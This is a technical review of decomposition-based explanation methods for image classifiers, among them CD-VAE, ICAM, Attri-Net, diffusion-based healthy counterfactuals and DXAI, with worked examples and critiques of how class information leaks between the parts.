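CD-VAE needs no baseline class. Yang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder G to reproduce the image and use its output as the class-irrelevant part, so x_irr = G(x). A classifier C receives what is left, x_rel = x − G(x), and learns to predict the class from it. The networks train together to minimise

L_G + γL_C, where

L_G = −E[log p(x | z)] + β·KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

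L_C = −log C_y(x − G(x)).

L_G is the usual loss of a variational autoencoder. The first term rewards rebuilding x from its code z, and the second keeps the distribution over codes, q(z | x), close to a standard normal, which limits how much information about x the code can carry. L_C is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the true class y.

The number β sets how tight the limit on the code is. A larger β makes x_irr blurrier and so moves more of the image into x_rel. Yang and colleagues used 0.2. The number γ sets the weight of classification relative to reconstruction, and a larger γ moves more class information into x_rel. When they trained models with values of γ across several orders of magnitude, the classifier's accuracy rose with γ and then levelled off, while reconstruction got worse at high values. They chose 2 as the best compromise.

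The argument for the method is that reconstruction and classification compete, so the autoencoder should take everything that isn't needed for classification and leave only the rest to the classifier. The weak point is that both parts can contain the same evidence, because their pixel values must add up to those of the input but the information in them need not.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the autoencoder outputs 0.9 times the input. For the input (3, 2), x_irr is (2.7, 1.8) and x_rel is (0.3, 0.2). The classifier can recover the label exactly by subtracting the second pixel of x_rel from the first and multiplying by 10. But x_irr also determines the label exactly. The loss is low because reconstruction is good and classification is perfect, even though the split hasn't separated class-relevant from class-irrelevant information.

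Class-relevant features can remain in x_irr even with a larger γ, the weight on the classification loss L_C. If the classifier already gives the true class a probability of 0.99, L_C is about 0.01, and doubling its weight has little effect. A cat's whiskers can stay in x_irr if the classifier can recognise the cat from its ears alone, and the reconstruction term favours leaving them there. VA-GAN's critic would penalise the remaining whiskers because real baseline images lack them, but CD-VAE has no equivalent critic.

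### Where the class information ended up

Yang and colleagues measured what each part contains by training three classifiers, one on whole images, one on x_rel and one on x_irr, and testing each on all three kinds of input. This is the unreadability test for leakage, with accuracy measured on new images. They used CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in 10 classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 203 classes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on Restricted ImageNet.

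| Dataset | Classifier trained on | Accuracy on x | Accuracy on x_rel | Accuracy on x_irr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | x | 96.01% | 92.68% | 18.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | x_rel | 95.81% | 96.20% | 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | x_irr | 51.84% | 25.67% | 75.25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | x | 82.53% | 11.17% | 65.26% |
| Restricted ImageNet | x_rel | 63.33% | 82.14% | 5.36% |
| Restricted ImageNet | x_irr | 44.46% | 1.71% | 74.08% |

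A new classifier trained on x_irr, the supposedly redundant part of each image, reached 75.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, the accuracy was 74.08%, not far below the 82.53% of a classifier given the whole image. x_irr therefore fails the standard of unreadability on both datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps useful class information even at a high γ.

Leakage would matter less if an ordinary classifier ignored the leaked information, since the split could still show what that classifier uses. This is plausible on CIFAR-10, where the classifier trained on whole images scored 92.68% on x_rel and only 18.86% on x_irr. It seems to rely mostly on evidence in x_rel.

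On Restricted ImageNet the result is reversed. The classifier trained on whole images correctly classified 65.26% of the class-irrelevant parts (x_irr) and 11.17% of the class-relevant parts (x_rel). Yang and colleagues mention x_rel as an exception, but their general statement that the classifier performs poorly on x_irr doesn't fit the 65.26% figure.

The 11.17% accuracy on x_rel is not decisive on its own, because a difference image looks unlike any photograph, and a network trained on photographs may fail on it even if it contains the right features. The 65.26% accuracy on x_irr is harder to dismiss. x_irr is what remains of a photograph after x_rel is subtracted, so this classifier lost only 17 of its 83 percentage points of accuracy when all the supposed evidence was removed. For this classifier, the split does not show what the decision depends on.

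It is unclear why the datasets differ. One possible reason is that the experiments used a more powerful autoencoder for the larger images, and a better autoencoder would reproduce more of the evidence in x_irr. CD-VAE describes only its own classifier, which was trained on x_rel and may rely on faint traces that no other network would use.

Adversarial attacks mainly affect x_rel. On ImageNet, they changed x_rel by an average straight-line distance of 41.0 and x_irr by 16.6. Yang and colleagues therefore classify attacked images from x_irr. This defence works only because x_irr still contains information about the class.

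### Separate codes, and classifiers that read the map

VA-GAN and CD-VAE are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have continued to develop similar methods for medical images, because healthy scans provide a natural baseline and outlining lesions by hand is expensive.

ICAM, the method of Bass and colleagues, adds the check that CD-VAE lacks. One encoder produces a content code that should be free of class information, and another produces an attribute code that should contain it. A discriminator learns to predict the class from the content code, while the content encoder is trained to prevent this. A generator then combines a patient's content code with an attribute code of the other class to produce a translated image. As in VA-GAN, the explanation is the difference between the translated image and the original, with a penalty on its size.

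The attribute code also feeds a classification layer, so a new scan doesn't need a diagnosis label. Sampling several attribute codes from the other class gives several maps for the same patient, whereas VA-GAN gives one map per image. The variation among these maps shows where the result is uncertain or the disease varies.

On the repeated ADNI test, ICAM scored slightly higher than VA-GAN (0.68 against 0.65), with standard deviations across patients of about 0.10 and 0.14 respectively. Bass and colleagues also compared the methods on scans of younger and older adults, where VA-GAN changed brightness but did not appear to change the shape of any brain region. *ICAM-reg* (2021) extended the method from classes to continuous quantities, such as scores on a memory and reasoning test.

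In early versions of ICAM, the attribute code was a plain list of numbers, and Bass and colleagues noticed that some class information went into the content code despite the discriminator meant to keep it out. Replacing the list with a larger, three-dimensional code helped. If the attribute code is too small to hold the class information the generator needs, the rest can end up in the content code, because a discriminator removes only the class information it can detect.

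Another line of work used VA-GAN's map as the input to a classifier. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023) introduced Attri-Net for chest X-rays, where one patient may have several conditions. For each condition, a generator produces a map that would remove it from the image, and a critic compares the result with real images that lack the condition. The method then shrinks the map to a coarse grid and passes it to a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. This grid is the classifier's only input, so x_rel contains everything the classifier uses.

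This reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Attri-Net*, an extended version, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.873 on the CheXpert dataset, compared with 0.875 for a standard network. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The maps also depended strongly on whether the condition was present. When they placed the explanations for one positive and three negative images side by side, between 68% and 95% of the total attribution fell on the positive image, depending on the dataset. An uninformative method would put 25% there.

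The location of the evidence was much less convincing, since only 7.5% to 21% of the attribution fell inside the regions experts had marked as diseased. Sun and colleagues suggested in the first paper that the rest might be real effects that occur with the condition but that the marking protocol left out. In the extended version, they also considered that the network might use features unrelated to the disease. On CheXpert, training it to stay within the marked regions raised the share inside them from 21% to 40% but lowered the AUC to 0.848.

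Attri-Net's design makes the less favourable reason easy to believe. The generator's training loss weights classification at 100 and the critic at 1. The generator could detect a condition in one place and draw a mark in another that the logistic regression can easily use. Only the step from map to decision is transparent, because the generator that turns the X-ray into the map is as opaque as any other deep network.

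### Healthy images from diffusion models

Diffusion models can produce x_irr after training on healthy examples alone. In the usual procedure, a model learns to remove noise from healthy scans. To explain a patient's scan, one adds a chosen amount of noise to it and then uses the model to remove the noise. The model has only learned healthy anatomy, so it should fill in healthy tissue where the lesion was. The difference between the original and denoised scans is the candidate for x_rel.

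The noise level is hard to choose. As Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models*, the noise must be strong enough to erase the lesion but weak enough to preserve the patient's own anatomy. Too little noise leaves the disease in x_irr, while too much turns x_irr into another person's brain, so that x_rel includes every difference between the two people.

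Using only healthy examples also changes x_rel to mean whatever is unusual about a scan, so an old injury or an imaging artefact counts as much as the disease of interest.

*Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models on brain scans, from simple autoencoders to diffusion models. The simplest autoencoder mostly copied its input, including lesions, so its residual revealed only 25 of 171 abnormalities. A variational autoencoder removed more lesions but blurred the rest of the brain, and detected 90. The best model, AutoDDPM, detected 159. It is a diffusion model that first finds regions likely to be abnormal and then changes only those.

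They also judged the healthy images themselves, which most earlier evaluations had neglected. One of their measures compares the distribution of restored scans with that of real healthy scans, which is close to the distribution-matching condition. Many models scored almost zero on this measure. In a separate test, 16 radiologists each rated the realism of 180 real and generated images, and gave real scans only slightly higher marks. AutoDDPM's images often passed as real, but Bercea and colleagues note that it still needs to improve at making large diseased areas look healthy, so a realistic x_irr can still show the disease.

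Lawry Aguila and colleagues made up for the missing healthy counterparts by adding synthetic lesions to roughly healthy scans, using lesion shapes from real stroke patients. This gave them the correct x_irr for every training image. They trained a diffusion model to produce the healthy scan by starting from the diseased one instead of from noise. On real stroke scans not used in training, its difference maps reached a Dice score of 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the next best method. (The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.) This is a large improvement, but the method requires knowledge of what the lesions look like, which image labels alone don't provide.

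Subtraction causes another problem when a model works on compressed images, as many diffusion models do. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes false alarms all over the scan, caused by detail lost in compression. To fix this, the method also compresses and rebuilds the original scan, then compares the healthy version with that reconstruction. This splits the scan into three parts: a healthy image, a difference due to disease, and a remainder that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. CD-VAE and other two-part splits have to put this remainder into x_rel.

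*PathoSyn* (2025) also treats a diseased scan as stable anatomy plus a deviation, but does so to generate scans. It runs the diffusion process on the deviation alone.

### Sorting disease from other changes in the residual

If a healthy image differs from the original in ways unrelated to the disease, the residual needs another step before it can serve as x_rel. Atad, Marka and colleagues (*Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, 2025) developed such a step for tumours that have spread to the spine and measured how much it adds.

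These tumours, called metastases, can destroy bone or make it grow. Lost bone (a lytic lesion) appears dark on a CT scan, and new bone (a blastic lesion) appears bright. Both can resemble the ordinary wear of an ageing spine. The data came from 440 patients at one hospital, with 5,644 vertebrae that a radiologist had labelled healthy or malignant, and the method used no lesion outlines.

It works in four steps:

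1. A diffusion autoencoder learns to compress a slice through each vertebra into a code and to rebuild the slice from it. This step uses all the vertebrae and no labels.
2. A logistic regression learns to tell healthy from malignant codes, using 300 healthy and 265 malignant vertebrae. To produce a healthy version of a new slice, the method shifts its code straight along the regression's weight vector until the predicted probability of malignancy is close to zero, and then decodes it.
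3. Subtracting the healthy version from the original gives a residual. Every connected region with a large enough difference becomes a candidate lesion.
4. The method tests the candidates one at a time. It keeps the original pixels in one candidate, replaces all the others with their healthy version, encodes the result and asks how much of the original probability of malignancy returns. (The formula divides the rise that this candidate causes by the rise that the whole original image causes.) It keeps candidates that score at least 0.5.

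Suppose a classifier gives a vertebra a malignancy probability of 0.90 and its healthy version a probability of 0. If revealing one bright patch brings the probability back to 0.81, the patch scores 0.9 and stays. If revealing a change at the vertebra's edge gives 0.09, that region scores 0.1 and is removed.

Hiding the other candidates addresses the redundancy that Baumgartner and colleagues described. A small lesion hardly affects the probability when a large one is visible, but it can still affect it when it is the only one shown.

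The second step is the same kind of nearest-image search that fails in the two-pixel example, but it searches codes instead of pixels. The weight vector is a filter, so a shift along it can also change features that the regression uses only to cancel a disturbance. Decoding keeps the result looking like a vertebra but does not prevent such changes. Atad and colleagues expect the edit to affect other factors entangled with malignancy, and they designed the fourth step to discard those changes.

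They tested the method on 94 malignant vertebrae from 17 other patients. Radiologists had outlined the lesions in these vertebrae. In the table, Dice measures how well the outlines of detected lesions match the radiologists' outlines, and F1 combines the share of lesions found with the share of detections that were correct.

| Method | Blastic F1 | Blastic Dice | Lytic F1 | Lytic Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
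| simple brightness threshold | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| residual, model trained only on healthy vertebrae | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| residual of the healthy edit | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| healthy edit with each region tested | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The raw residual, produced by a generative model and a subtraction, had a higher F1 than a brightness threshold that marks unusually bright or dark pixels, but its outlines of the lesions were only about as accurate. Testing each region gave better outlines. A good part of a raw residual is likely to be something other than evidence of the disease.

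The model trained only on healthy vertebrae produced a much worse residual, especially for lytic lesions, which can look like harmless fatty changes in the bone. This suggests that labelled examples of the disease are valuable.

Several features of the test favour the full method. All 94 vertebrae were malignant, so the test gives no estimate of false alarms in healthy ones. The method was also given each patient's lesion type in advance, which determined whether it kept the regions the edit had brightened or those it had darkened. In vertebrae with both lesion types, its advantage was not statistically significant.

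The lytic results are the least certain. Only 16 vertebrae had purely lytic lesions, and the outlines came from one radiologist. A second radiologist missed 15 of the first one's 61 lytic lesions and marked 37 others, for an F1 of 0.51. The region scores separated true from false candidates with an AUC of 0.93 for blastic lesions but only 0.62 for lytic ones, where 0.5 is chance. The regression had already given lytic vertebrae lower probabilities of malignancy, which left less evidence for testing each region.

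## How does DXAI split an input to explain a given classifier?

DXAI explains a trained classifier by training several generators, each of which produces an image from the input, so that their images add up to the input. One generator produces the class-relevant part, x_rel, and the others together produce the class-irrelevant part, x_irr. Kadar and Gilboa posted the preprint in December 2023, and their article appeared in the journal *The Visual Computer* in January 2026.

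Much of the design comes from a precursor, the 2023 method of Kadar, Brokman and Gilboa, which has no classifier to explain.

### Generators that divide the work

Suppose several neural networks, called branches, receive the same input, and the final output is the sum of their outputs. The branches have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, so the design doesn't assign them different roles. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, found that the branches still specialize during training.

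They trace this to gradient descent, which adjusts a weight in one branch by a product of the error in the total output and the weight's effect on that branch's output. If the target is 1 and branch A already outputs 1, the total has no error, so branch B can stay at zero for that input.

In their smallest experiment, each branch was a single artificial neuron and the training data had four points. They tried between 2 and 30 branches and trained each configuration 1,000 times. With 10 or more branches, training succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, however, the number of active branches hardly changed as they added more, and the rest ended up with outputs close to zero for every input. In a larger experiment, a classifier of small photographs had 16 branches. Two of them were good at recognizing both horses and deer, but one responded mainly to close-ups of heads and the other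 to whole bodies.

Brokman and Gilboa produced images by summing the outputs of nine generators, which learned to produce different features without feature labels. For faces, different generators produced shiny highlights, soft lighting, colour and texture. For animals, they produced fur textures, colour patterns, whiskers and outlines, or eyes and noses.

This split is useful, but none of the nine branches corresponds to the class. Whiskers and fur can both be evidence of a cat, yet they may end up in different branches. A silent branch would also be useless as x_rel. Explaining a class requires training that forces the evidence for it into one chosen branch.

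### Giving the generators a class

Both projects adapted an existing image translator. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a GAN that can turn a photograph of a cat into a dog or a wild animal in the same pose. A small mapping network converts the desired class and some random numbers into a style code of 64 numbers. The generator receives the photograph and the style code. The code determines how much the generator's later layers scale and shift their feature maps, so one generator can produce every class.

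The discriminator has one output per class. Its dog output, for example, scores whether an image is a real photograph of a dog. A generated dog that looks realistic but resembles a fox should get a low score on that output.

Choi and colleagues wanted to turn one cat into many different dogs, so they included a loss that rewards variety. They also included a loss that penalizes differences between the original cat and the result of translating the dog back. Variety is a disadvantage in an explanation, which needs the smallest change, so Kadar and colleagues made the style code depend only on the class and removed the network that copies a style from a reference photograph. They also dropped the loss for translating back because they did not want to assume that every change between classes is reversible.

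They replaced the single generator with several and added direct connections from each generator's early layers to its late ones, which preserve fine detail. If g_i(k) is the output of branch i for the input x under the style of class k, the generated image is

x̂(k) = g_1(k) + g_2(k) + … + g_n(k).

This sum should be close to x when the style is that of the input's own class, y. The first branch, g_1(y), is then x_rel, and the sum of the other branches is x_irr. These other branches are called the shared branches below, because they should produce only what the classes have in common.

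### Alpha-blending

To keep class evidence out of the shared branches, Kadar and colleagues introduced a technique they call alpha-blending. During training, the generators process each image under the style of its own class y and again under the style of another class a. For every batch of training images, the method draws a random number α_i between 0 and 1 for each shared branch. It then builds two images:

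x̂(y) = g_1(y) + Σ [α_i g_i(y) + (1 − α_i) g_i(a)]

x̂(a) = g_1(a) + Σ [α_i g_i(a) + (1 − α_i) g_i(y)]

The sums run over the shared branches, from 2 to n. Suppose the input is a cat and the other class is dog. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and at one pixel a shared branch outputs 0.5 under the cat style and 0.1 under the dog style. The table shows what the branch contributes to each image.

| α | Contribution to the cat image | Contribution to the dog image |
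|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The cat image gets more of the dog version than of the cat version half of the time. The average contribution to both images is 0.3, so the branch can't reliably make one of them look more like a cat.

The difference between 0.5 and 0.1 also makes the reconstruction worse. The cat image should match the input, but no branch receives α, so the other branches can at best compensate for the average contribution of 0.3. The actual contribution varies uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5, which gives it a variance of 0.4²/12 and adds about 0.013 to the average squared error. This extra error would disappear if the branch output 0.3 under both styles. Training therefore pushes the shared branches to ignore the class style, and only the first branch can vary with the class without this penalty.

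The reconstruction loss also includes absolute error, which penalizes small differences more than squared error does. A difference of 0.04 adds only 0.00013 to the average squared error but 0.01 to the average absolute error.

Each shared branch has its own α, which prevents two branches from cancelling each other's differences. If one branch outputs 0.5 for cat and 0.1 for dog while another does the reverse, their sum is 0.6 under either style. A single α would keep the sum at 0.6, but separate values make it vary, which raises the expected squared error by 0.027. Using separate values is stricter than necessary, because x_irr depends only on the sum.

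It would be simpler to penalise the difference between g_i(y) and g_i(a) directly. Kadar and Gilboa write that such penalties often led to shared branches with almost no output. Shrinking the output of these branches is an easy way to remove the difference if the first branch can produce the whole image.

For squared errors, though, alpha-blending amounts to a penalty on the difference, equal on average to the squared difference divided by 12. Shared branches that output nothing would also avoid that penalty. Beyond this penalty, blending has the discriminator score the mixed images, as does the explained classifier in DXAI. A mixture of a cat's pointed ear and a dog's hanging ear might show two faint outlines, and the discriminator could recognise the image as fake even if the pixel errors were small.

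The precursor has separate safeguards against empty shared branches. It penalises the total output of the first branch and encourages the shared branches to contribute equally.

A more important limitation of alpha-blending is that the shared branches still receive the whole photograph, including the cat, even though they learn to ignore the class style. A shared branch could copy the photograph under both styles, and the direct connections between layers make this easy. There would then be no difference to penalise and the reconstruction would be perfect, but x_irr would contain all the class information. DXAI therefore needs other losses to remove the cat from x_irr.

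### The precursor's test with circles and rectangles

In the tests on synthetic shapes described earlier, the precursor's first branch showed the feature that defined the classes, which was the white rectangle in one test and the dark shape in the other.

This is a good check that the class labels control the split, because both tests used the same kind of images, but the evidence is only example pictures. Kadar and colleagues measure quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the sum of the branches with the input, so a network that put the whole image in the wrong branch could still have a perfect PSNR. Since the images were synthetic, they could have compared the first branch with the true white rectangle.

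One of the precursor's losses, which encourages a single branch to dominate at each pixel, also suits these images better than photographs in which colour is the evidence. Branch outputs of 0.6 and 0 incur no penalty, while outputs of 0.3 and 0.3 do, even though their sum is the same. This suits a white rectangle, which can belong entirely to one branch, but a pixel on a red pepper has to be divided between x_irr and x_rel. DXAI's training objective leaves this loss out.

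### DXAI's five losses

DXAI extends the precursor to any number of classes and adds the classifier to be explained, whose weights stay fixed. Kadar and Gilboa pick the other class a at random for each training image and train the networks with a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 2 | make the generated image look like a real member of class a |
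| agreement | 1 | make the discriminator classify images as the explained classifier does |
| classification | 2 | make the explained classifier assign a generated image to its intended class |
| reconstruction | 4 | keep both generated images close to the input |
| extra reconstruction | 4 | reproduce the input accurately where x_rel is large |

The adversarial loss comes from StarGAN v2:

L_adv = E[log D_y(x)] + E[log(1 − D_a(x̂(a)))].

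D_k is the discriminator's probability that an image is a real member of class k. The discriminator learns to raise this expression and the generators learn to lower it. If the discriminator gives a generated dog image a probability of 0.2 of being real, the second term is −0.22. If the generators improve the image until the probability is 0.7, the term falls to −1.20.

The agreement loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the discriminator's class probabilities and those of the explained classifier, measured on real images. If the classifier misclassifies foxes as dogs, for example, the discriminator learns to give foxes a high dog score too, which moves its criteria for a realistic dog closer to the classifier's.

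The classification loss is −log p_k(x̂(k)), where p_k is the explained classifier's probability for the intended class. If the classifier gives a generated dog image a probability of 0.9 for dog, the loss is 0.11, and at a probability of 1/3 the loss is 1.10.

The reconstruction loss is d(x, x̂(y)) + d(x, x̂(a)), where d is the same distance as in DXAI's definition of the nearest neutral image. The precursor compared the input only with the image generated in its own class. DXAI also compares it with the image generated in the other class, so when the cat is changed into a dog, the image should keep the cat's pose and background.

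Kadar and Gilboa noticed that the regions where the classes differ most were the hardest to reproduce. The extra reconstruction loss therefore counts errors again at pixels where the first branch's absolute output is above its average over the image. If the absolute outputs at four pixels are 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.50, the average is 0.15 and only the error at the last pixel counts twice.

The losses are on different scales, so giving reconstruction a weight of 4 and classification a weight of 2 doesn't make reconstruction twice as important. Kadar and Gilboa also describe an optional loss that reduces the correlation between the branches' internal features, but they leave it out of the full objective.

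In the pictures in the DXAI paper's main text, the classifier being explained is DXAI's own discriminator, which can classify an image by choosing the class with the highest output. On most of the paper's datasets, it was at least as accurate as the alternative classifiers. On the animal photographs, its accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 97.5% for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 90.6% for a simpler network.

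This choice weakens those pictures as evidence that DXAI can explain a given classifier, because the discriminator was trained alongside the generators and the agreement loss has no effect if it compares the discriminator with itself. The splits for ResNet-18 and the simpler network are better evidence. For the simpler network, x_rel was blurrier and included some background features, which Kadar and Gilboa attribute to the network's lower accuracy.

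### Why the first branch is zero for the other class

DXAI sets g_1(a) to zero because the two generated images do not determine the split. This forces the image in the other class to come entirely from the shared branches.

Suppose one class contains aerial photographs with cars and the other contains photographs without them. At one pixel, a bright car has the value 0.8, and the road under it would have the value 0.3. Each row of the table produces both images exactly.

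| Shared branches | First branch, with car | First branch, without car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the class-irrelevant part contains the car, and the explanation of a photograph with a car is blank. If the first branch is set to zero for the class without cars, only the first row is possible, where the road is in x_irr and the car is in x_rel.

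Kadar and Gilboa prefer such positive explanations because a picture of a car is easier to understand than a picture of what to subtract from it. In one of their aerial photographs, setting the first branch to zero made the cars in x_rel clearer. They also argue that setting it to zero reduces irrelevant detail in x_rel, since the shared branches must produce a realistic image without the first branch. It also prevents the shared branches from becoming empty, because the image in the other class would then be blank.

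The argument works less well for an aerial photograph without cars. The other class is "car", and the shared branches have to produce it alone. If they succeed, x_irr contains a car that is not in the photograph, and x_rel has to subtract it. So setting the branch to zero favours positive explanations only for a class that has something the other class lacks.

### Why x_irr overshoots

Setting g_1(a) to zero also changes what the method learns. If the shared branches ignore the class style, as alpha-blending intends, the image in the other class is the same as x_irr:

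x̂(a) = 0 + g_2 + … + g_n = x_irr.

Every loss on that image is then a loss on x_irr. The classification loss becomes −log p_a(x_irr), where a can be any class except the input's own. Its average over the c − 1 possible choices is

−(1/(c − 1)) Σ log p_k(x_irr), summed over every class k other than y.

This average is lowest when the original class has a probability of zero and the other classes have equal probabilities. DXAI's definition instead requires a probability of 1/c for every class. The table shows the loss for a photograph of a cat when the other classes are dog and wild animal.

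| Probabilities for x_irr (cat, dog, wild) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 4.06 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss falls steeply as the cat evidence disappears, but it continues to fall past the neutral point. With two classes, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the other class a probability of 1, so it should classify the class-irrelevant part of a photograph of a woman as a man. With 100 classes, the error is much smaller because the target for the original class is 0 instead of 0.01. Several of DXAI's tests have only two classes, including those on faces, brain scans and aerial photographs.

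The adversarial loss has the same effect because it requires the shared branches to produce a convincing member of the other class. The reconstruction loss has the opposite effect because it penalises the distance between x and x_irr.

A simplified case with two classes shows where these forces balance if one ignores the discriminator. Suppose x_irr moves away from x in a straight line, and each unit of distance lowers the classifier's log-odds for the original class by s. Let each unit of distance also add r to the reconstruction loss, measured relative to the weight of the classification loss. A small further step then lowers the classification loss at a rate of s·p_y(x_irr) and raises the reconstruction loss at a rate of r. The two balance when

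p_y(x_irr) = r/s.

If r is 1 and s is 2, the original class ends with a probability of 0.5, which is neutral. If the classifier responds more sharply and s is 10, the probability falls to 0.1. If s is less than 1, x_irr stays at x because even the first step loses more than it gains. The training objective does not set r/s to one half, and s can differ from image to image.

This agrees with what Kadar and Gilboa observed on the animal photographs. They subtracted increasing fractions of x_rel from the photographs and averaged the classifier's probabilities. The original class became less likely, but the classifier came to favour the other classes instead of giving all classes equal probability. Kadar and Gilboa acknowledge that this departs from the ideal.

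The DXAI paper argues that x_irr should be neutral because the other class is chosen at random, so x_irr is not committed to any particular class. This explains why a cat's x_irr should not favour dogs over wild animals, or the reverse. But it doesn't make cats as likely as the other two, because the random choice never includes the input's own class. With only two classes, the choice isn't random because there is only one other class.

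The loss would have the right target if it averaged over all c classes, including the original one. It would then be −(1/c) Σ log p_k(x_irr), which equals D + log c, where D is the measure that Kadar and Gilboa minimised on single images. This loss is lowest exactly when x_irr is neutral.

How much the overshoot matters depends on what the viewer wants from x_rel. In the two-pixel example, the input (3, 2) has the true evidence (1, 0). A complete translation to the other class gives x_irr = (1, 2) and x_rel = (2, 0), which puts the evidence in the correct pixel but makes it twice as strong as it should be. In photographs, an overshoot can also add features of the other class. A woman's x_irr might gain a faint beard, and x_rel would then contain the negative of that beard along with her lipstick.

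DXAI can also make the opposite error and leave class evidence in x_irr. The derivation assumes that the shared branches' output does not depend on the style, but the losses only discourage this dependence. To explain a cat, DXAI takes x_irr from the shared branches under the cat style. If their output still depends slightly on that style, x_irr can contain cat evidence that was missing from the images in the other classes during training.

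### Does the number of branches matter?

Two branches would be enough to produce x_rel and x_irr. In the precursor, Kadar and colleagues compared one, two and five branches on the synthetic shapes and on photographs of faces, and more branches gave a higher PSNR. To check whether this was only because five branches have more weights, they also trained a single large generator of about the same total size, but it did even worse. They suggest that specialised branches complement each other.

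Kadar and Gilboa repeated the comparison in DXAI on animals and faces. With only two branches, the PSNR was lower and the classification loss was higher throughout training. In a separate test, removing the extra reconstruction loss lowered the PSNR. They stopped these runs early for lack of time (the branch comparison after 150,000 steps), so the tests show a trend, not a final result.

These are reasonable grounds for using several branches to reproduce images, but they give little reason to think that the split itself improves, since PSNR measures only the sum of the parts. A lower classification loss isn't clearly an improvement either, because it can mean that x_irr has moved further past the neutral point.

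### Splitting a new image

After training, DXAI no longer needs the discriminator, alpha-blending or a second class. It splits a new image in four steps:

1. The explained classifier predicts a class.
2. The mapping network converts that class into a style code.
3. Every generator receives the image and the style code and produces an output.
4. The first output is x_rel, and the sum of the others is x_irr.

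The two parts add up only approximately to the input. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.62, the first branch outputs 0.20 and the shared branches output 0.40. The remaining 0.02 is a reconstruction error and belongs to neither part. CD-VAE calculates x_rel as the input minus x_irr, which would give 0.22 here and include the error. DXAI takes x_rel directly from the first branch, which keeps such errors out of the explanation. But when Kadar and Gilboa subtract x_rel from the original photograph to test the result, the error stays in the image they give to the classifier.

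The procedure is less reliable when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the generators receive a photograph of a cat and the dog style. The first branch is not trained to handle this combination, because training sets its output to zero unless the style matches the image's true class. Misclassifications are often the decisions that most need an explanation, and they are not rare. ResNet-18 misclassified about 14% of the aerial test photographs.

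## In what sense are these splits computed without gradients?

DXAI splits a new image by running its networks only forwards, from input to output. Kadar and Gilboa list this as an advantage and write that the method is fast because it computes no gradients. This is true once the generators are trained, but every training step computes gradients, including gradients of the classifier being explained.

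The gradient of a classifier's dog score is a list of slopes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each slope measures how fast the score changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, but it requires the network's weights.

### What each method needs from the classifier

VA-GAN and CD-VAE also train by gradient descent, but without differentiating an outside classifier. VA-GAN's generator learns from its critic's gradients, and CD-VAE's autoencoder learns from the gradients of a classifier trained alongside it. After training, both methods also need only forward passes.

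DXAI's classification loss depends on the explained classifier, because the generators have to learn which changes to an image would affect the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a pixel rises by 0.5 for each unit of some generator weight, and the classifier's dog score rises by 3 for each unit of that pixel. The dog score then rises by 1.5 for each unit of the weight. The 3 is the slope of the classifier's dog score with respect to the pixel, which is what gradient-based saliency maps display.

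An online service that returns only probabilities does not return the gradients DXAI needs to train its generators. DXAI as published therefore cannot explain such a classifier, although the trained generators need only its predicted class.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sorts other explanation methods by the access they require. White-box methods, such as Grad-CAM, use a network's internal layers. Grad-CAM builds a coarse saliency map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients is a grey-box method because it needs the gradient but no other internal information. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the input.

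Perturbation methods are black-box because they only change the input and record how the output changes. RISE hides random parts of the image. LIME hides superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and fits a simple model to the results.

| Method | Access to the explained classifier | Training data for the explanation | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXAI | gradients during training, then only the predicted class | labelled images | one forward pass through the classifier and each generator |
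| VA-GAN | none | images of a baseline class and a class of interest | one forward pass through the generator |
| CD-VAE | none | labelled images | one forward pass through the autoencoder |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers and gradients | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| integrated gradients | gradients | none | many forward and backward passes |
| RISE, LIME | outputs | none | many forward passes |

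### When training pays off

Chockler and colleagues timed the existing methods on one graphics card. Grad-CAM took barely longer than classifying the image. The other gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds per image, LIME about 4 and RISE about 10.

Technion, Gilboa's university, offers the invention to companies on a page titled *DXAI explaining classification by image decomposition*. The page advertises a speed-up of orders of magnitude over existing techniques but gives no measurements. Such a speed-up is plausible over RISE but not over Grad-CAM, because DXAI has to run the classifier, as Grad-CAM does, and then several generators.

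Any saving per image also has to make up for the training time:

images needed to break even = training time / time saved per image

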